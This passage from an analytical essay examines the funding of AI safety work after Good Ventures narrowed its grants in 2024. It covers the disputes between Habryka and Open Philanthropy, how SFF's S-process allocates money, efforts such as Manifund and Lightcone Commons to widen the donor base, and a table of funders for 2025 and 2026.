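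### Right-of-centre policy work

In later comments on LessWrong, Habryka argued that the restrictions went well beyond the official exits. He claimed that Open Philanthropy would fund no policy work even slightly right of centre because Moskovitz was active in Democratic politics. As a result, he said, policy groups would avoid working with Republicans. He also listed many of the people and organisations that had shaped AI safety and said that most could no longer get money. Habryka labelled all this speculative, and parts of the list were guesses. Two of the groups he discussed, the Alignment Research Center and the evaluation organisation METR, had mostly chosen to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest.

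In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum member repeated the claim about politics, and another replied "This is false" without giving evidence. Others pointed to earlier grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and to the American Conservative Union for a criminal justice project. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had funded groups on the American right, but not that it would still do so for AI work. Habryka had an AI model search the 2024 grants for any to right-of-centre US policy groups and found no clear example. He admitted that less than a year had passed since the change and that the model's classifications were imperfect.

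Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, gave a fuller answer in late 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but said that the boundary was fuzzy and far from Habryka's description. The claim was therefore partly right but too sweeping.

Muehlhauser also argued more broadly that some projects are better off with other donors. Policy groups outside the US may do better with local funding, and some organisations prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies or other grantees. Other donors can also be quicker, or better suited to a grant of a particular size. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other donors on catastrophic risks, and in the past year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other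 than Good Ventures, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He said that millions of dollars were available for conservative AI policy work, but good projects were scarce.

This weakens the idea that a refusal from Good Ventures was final, but it does not make the other donors an equal substitute, because Muehlhauser also said they turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Habryka also disputed that there was a shortage of projects, and thought Open Philanthropy was out of touch with many of the people who could run them.

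### The podcast and the partial reversal

Habryka explained his view at length in Aceso Under Glass' podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, released on 28 April 2025. He said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a project had to be good and its reputational risk had to be obviously low, and Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. This account is compatible with Good Ventures' own explanation, since a donor with no time to hear the case for a doubtful grant will tend to rule out the whole category.

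The hosts, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which they read at the end. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a listener took Habryka to be saying that Open Philanthropy would do a fine job without Good Ventures' constraints. Habryka disagreed. He thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even after allowing for its donor, though he was much less confident about that.

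Another listener objected that "reputation" left out the responsibility and strain Moskovitz had described. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture. After the episode appeared on the EA Forum as *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a commenter who admitted knowing little of the background suggested that Moskovitz mainly objected, on moral grounds, to racist views he believed the rationalist community tolerated. Moskovitz's remarks about platforms fit this reading, but he never ranked his reasons, and it would not explain why Good Ventures stopped funding insect welfare.

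On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported a partial reversal in *An update from Good Ventures*. Good Ventures was again open to funding research on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term prospects. The update gave no reason and did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or rationalist groups. Good Ventures' leaders may have had more time than they did sixteen months earlier, but a change in which areas they believed in, or expected to cause trouble, would explain the choice equally well.

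Open Philanthropy did not consider the reversal a huge change, because it could increasingly send promising projects to other donors. It was still looking for more donors. The next day it published Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), in which Berger and Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, urged new philanthropists to enter the field.

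## Proposals for a wider base of funders, and what became of them

Berger and Givens were appealing for more donors, which nearly everyone in the dispute already said they wanted. Moskovitz wanted other donors to share the strain, and Habryka wanted donors who would fund what Moskovitz would not.

The case for more funders has three premises: one funder supplies most of the money, it turns down some good projects because of staff shortages and its donors' own limits, and other funders would choose differently. If these hold, more funders would mean that some of those projects get funded and that any one funder's exit does less damage. The funding shares for 2023 and 2024 support the first premise, and the exits of 2024 support the second. The third is harder to establish, since a new funder may take its advice from the same people as the old one.

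Having more funders also has drawbacks. A commenter on the June 2024 announcement argued that a decentralised field can no longer withhold money from projects that damage everyone's reputation. FTX had quickly funded things that looked bad, which had made Open Philanthropy look worse. The more freely funders differ, the more likely one of them is to fund something the others think harmful. How much this matters depends on how often a dominant funder's refusal stops a bad project compared with how often it stops a good one, and nobody in the thread had figures for that.

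Finding new donors also takes time that grants rarely cover. Another commenter pointed out that a nonprofit typically gets $200,000 for work that costs $200,000, while a fast-growing company may put 20% to 60% of its costs into sales and marketing. A third blamed senior people in EA for relying on two funders and discouraging attempts to find more. This commenter regretted having steered people away from "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

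Whether a new funder is independent of Good Ventures depends on whose money it gives, whose judgement it follows and whose reputation suffers if a grant goes wrong. The FTX Future Fund had its own money and largely its own grantmakers, but Moskovitz said its existence had not protected him, because outsiders saw him as just another adherent of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

### How SFF divides its money

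The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was the largest alternative for most of this period. It uses the S-process, or "Simulation Process", in which evaluators called recommenders state how valuable they think further money would be for each applicant (SFF, 2023). Software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving the next slice of money to the applicant that recommender values funding most at that point.

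Suppose that two recommenders, Ann and Ben, can each allocate $200,000 in slices of $100,000. They rate the value of a dollar to three applicants like this:

| Applicant and slice | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first $100,000 | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| X, second $100,000 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Y, first $100,000 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Y, second $100,000 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Z, first $100,000 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
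| Z, second $100,000 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Ann goes first and funds X. Ben then funds Z. On her second turn, Ann funds Y, which she rates at 6, because she rates more money for X at only 4. Ben funds Z again. X and Y end up with $100,000 each and Z with $200,000, even though Ann thinks Z is worthless. If the two had pooled their money and followed the average, X would have got $200,000 and Z only $100,000.

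The funder rates the recommenders in a similar way, which determines how much money is allocated according to each one's judgement. The funder can still change the final grants. The method is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, which makes the third premise more plausible but also makes an embarrassing grant harder to stop. In 2025 SFF added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocates money by the average of everyone's ratings. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million announced in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

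Tallinn was the only funder in SFF's 2025 round, so its money was clearly independent of Good Ventures. So was the judgement of its twelve recommenders, though SFF drew on a small pool of people. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka estimated that about half of SFF's recommenders had historically had to recuse themselves from assessing Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff.

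SFF also tried to bring in other donors. About $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipient raised money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted these terms got a boost in the S-process.

### Lightspeed and the charge of discouragement

Lightcone had helped build the S-process software and used it in 2023 to run Lightspeed Grants. Habryka wanted Lightspeed to let donors other than Tallinn distribute money in the same way, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and SFF's round in the second half of that year. The two had similar applicants. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million and SFF $9.16 million. SFF set its amounts after seeing Lightspeed's, to avoid overfunding applicants to both. Lightspeed's different recommenders added some independent judgement, but it brought in little money from donors other than Tallinn.

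Habryka accused Open Philanthropy of helping to cause the concentration of funding that it later called a structural risk. He said it had declined to fund his work on SFF and Lightspeed, and that its staff had discouraged him from that work, mostly in casual conversations. He had largely stopped working on Lightspeed, partly because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong.

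A forum member doubted that Open Philanthropy's money would have diversified funding. The member argued that Tallinn seemed the natural person to pay for the system, since he already wanted to give on a large scale. If Open Philanthropy paid instead, the arrangement would amount to regranting unless the money went into an endowment that Open Philanthropy could not take back. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, and that the aim was to attract donors beyond Tallinn. He conceded that it was not crazy for Open Philanthropy to think Tallinn better placed to pay.

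Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He said that when FTX appeared, he had felt that more funders were on their way. He had not thought two were enough, but he had seen momentum, which then disappeared. Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's account, so his reply does not establish what the staff said to Habryka.

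### Regranting, an endowment and outside advice

Manifund began in 2023 and adopted the Future Fund's regranting method. Its regrantors choose projects independently, anyone can donate to a regrantor or directly to a project, and the proposals and grants are public. This gives it a good claim to independence in money and judgement, and the public record makes it easier to see who chose a grant. But it is small, having made 144 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, roughly 1% of the giving in its own survey of funders. Some of that money came from another fund on the list, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which put $1.75 million through Manifund that year.

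A bolder proposal was for Good Ventures to make one large, unconditional grant to a legally separate organisation. The commenter who suggested it thought Good Ventures could then say that it did not control later grants. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team told him that critics would never accept that excuse, and he had come to agree. He cited the anger in San Francisco over Boudin as an example.

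Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect the donors' reputation, and he disliked using intermediaries to hide a connection. He still thought an endowment would have made funding more diverse, but feared it was too late. An endowment would make its own decisions and would be financially independent once Good Ventures had handed over the money, but Moskovitz would still be blamed for decisions he could not control. He said he might return to the idea in some years if real plurality proved impossible.

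Open Philanthropy chose to advise other donors instead. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* described supporting other funders as a long-held ambition that the organization had begun to pursue at scale, with "a surprising degree of early success". By then, Good Ventures was spending nearly fast enough for Moskovitz and Tuna to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, so further growth would depend more on other people's money.

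Habryka doubted that this would produce independent funders. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff would go on protecting Moskovitz's reputation even when advising someone else. If a donor with more than about $200 million appeared, he preferred that some staff leave and set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz replied that he had power over Open Philanthropy mainly because it had no alternative donors, and that he would be happy to leave its board. Another commenter said that many think tanks start with one funder and later develop their own reputations.

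Advising other donors brings in new money, and each donor can still turn down a recommendation. But if Open Philanthropy's staff wrongly pass over a project, a second donor who sees only their recommendations is unlikely to fund it either.

### What individual donors could do

Individual donors can avoid this problem by looking for projects themselves. In December 2024 Todd argued that such donors could probably do somewhat more good per dollar than Good Ventures, even though it had more than twenty extremely capable people choosing its grants. They did not need better judgement, because they could give where Good Ventures could not or would not. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, for example, and many think tanks outside the US did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

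Todd also thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, or projects that needed money fast. A small donor could act as an "angel", finding a project early and passing it on to Open Philanthropy once it was ready to grow. SFF had just allocated over $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, and still left funding gaps. One reader replied that the post had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have.

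The argument does not imply that every neglected project is good. Todd's list of gaps included work that Open Philanthropy had rejected as below its funding bar, and he said only that some of it might still be worth funding. He expected other donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which was a reason to give early.

In late 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and publicly asked for $3 million to get through the next year. Habryka said that two of its three main funders had gone and that the third, SFF, would in effect give half as much, for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of Lightcone's work. Lightcone had returned about half of what it got from the FTX Future Fund and spent another 15% on legal fees. Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it. Tallinn and the organisation that runs SFF's process had provided $1.7 million towards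 Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. In return, Tallinn would hold back half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had recovered $1.29 million. Habryka estimated, very roughly, that this left one sixth of the funding available in 2022.

Large gifts from individuals had already kept Lightcone going in 2023, when Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each. The public appeal then worked, and Habryka reported that donations over the following year almost exactly matched Lightcone's spending, which was $3.1 million after subtracting its earnings. Some of these donations may have come from institutions, since SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone in 2025, including $500,000 as a matching pledge.

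A year later Lightcone was again within a month of running out of money. Habryka asked for $2 million to continue as before and expected Lightcone to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation site Every.org showed about $1.46 million, not counting money given elsewhere. Lightcone survived, but Habryka had written an appeal of nearly 15,000 words to raise the money, and an at-cost grant does not pay for that kind of work.

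Most nonprofits would also find Lightcone's method hard to copy. LessWrong had more than four million users in 2025, and several donors said they gave partly to repay what they had gained from it. One of them, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gave $3,000 but thought other projects would probably make better use of further donations once Lightcone had the $3 million it needed.

### Who was paying by 2026

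By November 2026 the field had more funders and much more money. The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin, which combines published grants, stated plans and the compiler's estimates. The 2026 column is a forecast for the full year.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
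| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100M |
| SFF | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Others | $32M | $93M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

The share fell even though Coefficient Giving was expanding fast, because Manifund expects the other funders' total to rise more than fivefold. Neither percentage is precise. The $1 billion covers all of Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risks, including biosecurity. If a quarter of it went to risks other than AI, the share for 2026 would be 47%. The 2025 figure likewise includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly, and it leaves out Astralis, which had already made grants by then.

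Part of the $1 billion was also still only planned. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving had publicly listed about $287 million in grants for 2026. Manifund found three unlisted commitments worth about $240 million in total, the largest of which was $160 million to an organisation called Resolution.

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and the LTFF put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons as it closed. These overlaps barely change the total, but the number of rows is a poor guide to the number of separate donors.

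SFF's main round grew from $34.33 million in 2025 to $63.13 million in 2026. Tallinn's contribution hardly changed, at $34.10 million. All of the growth came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder and gave $29.03 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, had co-funded a round in 2023, although Manifund calls the 2026 round SFF's first with more than one funder. SFF's recommenders, rather than Coefficient Giving's staff, still evaluated grants from this money. But SFF had been the main alternative to Moskovitz's money, and nearly half of its main round now came from him.

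The wider round also led to disputes over control of what got funded. SFF's organisers did not process some grants that recommenders had chosen, and their chief executive acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The organisers consulted nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 disputed grants but did not give those organisations a veto. In October SFF withdrew a recommendation for Wentworth, whose 2023 post had helped start the argument about the funding gap, citing public statements it found objectionable. Applicants whom Good Ventures turned down for reasons other than the quality of their work could therefore face similar limits at other funders.

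In July 2026, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a closer test of what he had wanted Lightspeed to become. Any suitable donor can join a round, choose which evaluators to follow and split the cost of a project with others who want to fund it. If one donor would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the rest. No funder can block another's grant.

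Moskovitz joined this too, with about $5 million planned for the first round. The platform charges a 3% fee, so he was set to pay up to $150,000 to an organisation that Good Ventures had refused to fund. He could still choose which evaluators to trust, so his participation does not mean he had changed his mind about the rationalists.

At the launch, Habryka listed funders whose tentative commitments totalled about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it. The site later raised its estimate for the round to $45 million but stopped giving amounts for most donors, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from new donors. Its evaluators include Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, both SFF recommenders in 2025, and Parikh and Lundin from EA Funds. The number of grantmaking organisations has grown faster than the number of funding sources, and the same few people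 do much of the evaluation.

Longview and Astralis probably did more to bring in new donors. Longview, which advises wealthy philanthropists, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. A hiring page that it later took down gave a target of $200 million for 2026. Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, and no single donor dominates. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million across AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, so the table overstates its AI safety giving.

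The OpenAI Foundation made the biggest difference to Coefficient Giving's share. Without the foundation's expected $250 million, that share would be 62% for 2026 instead of 54%. The foundation is independent of Moskovitz in money, judgement and reputation, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience programme. A researcher whose findings might hurt OpenAI could reasonably worry about relying on the foundation. Astralis, by contrast, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the firms its policy grants might affect. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, so outsiders could not check what it was willing to support.

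McCaleb's Navigation Fund, which had covered some of the animal welfare work that Good Ventures dropped, once planned to give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened and that the plan is no longer on the fund's website.

A much larger group of donors may come from the AI companies' own staff. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) expected a lot of new money from people able to sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. He feared that busy new donors would choose safe, easily explained projects or give their money to cautious institutions that all made the same mistakes. Evaluators were already short of time. In SFF's 2026 round, more than 200 applications remained after an initial filter, and recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the work. Zvi spent far more, sometimes several times as much, and still found that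 nobody could keep so many applications in mind. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, which he planned to do.
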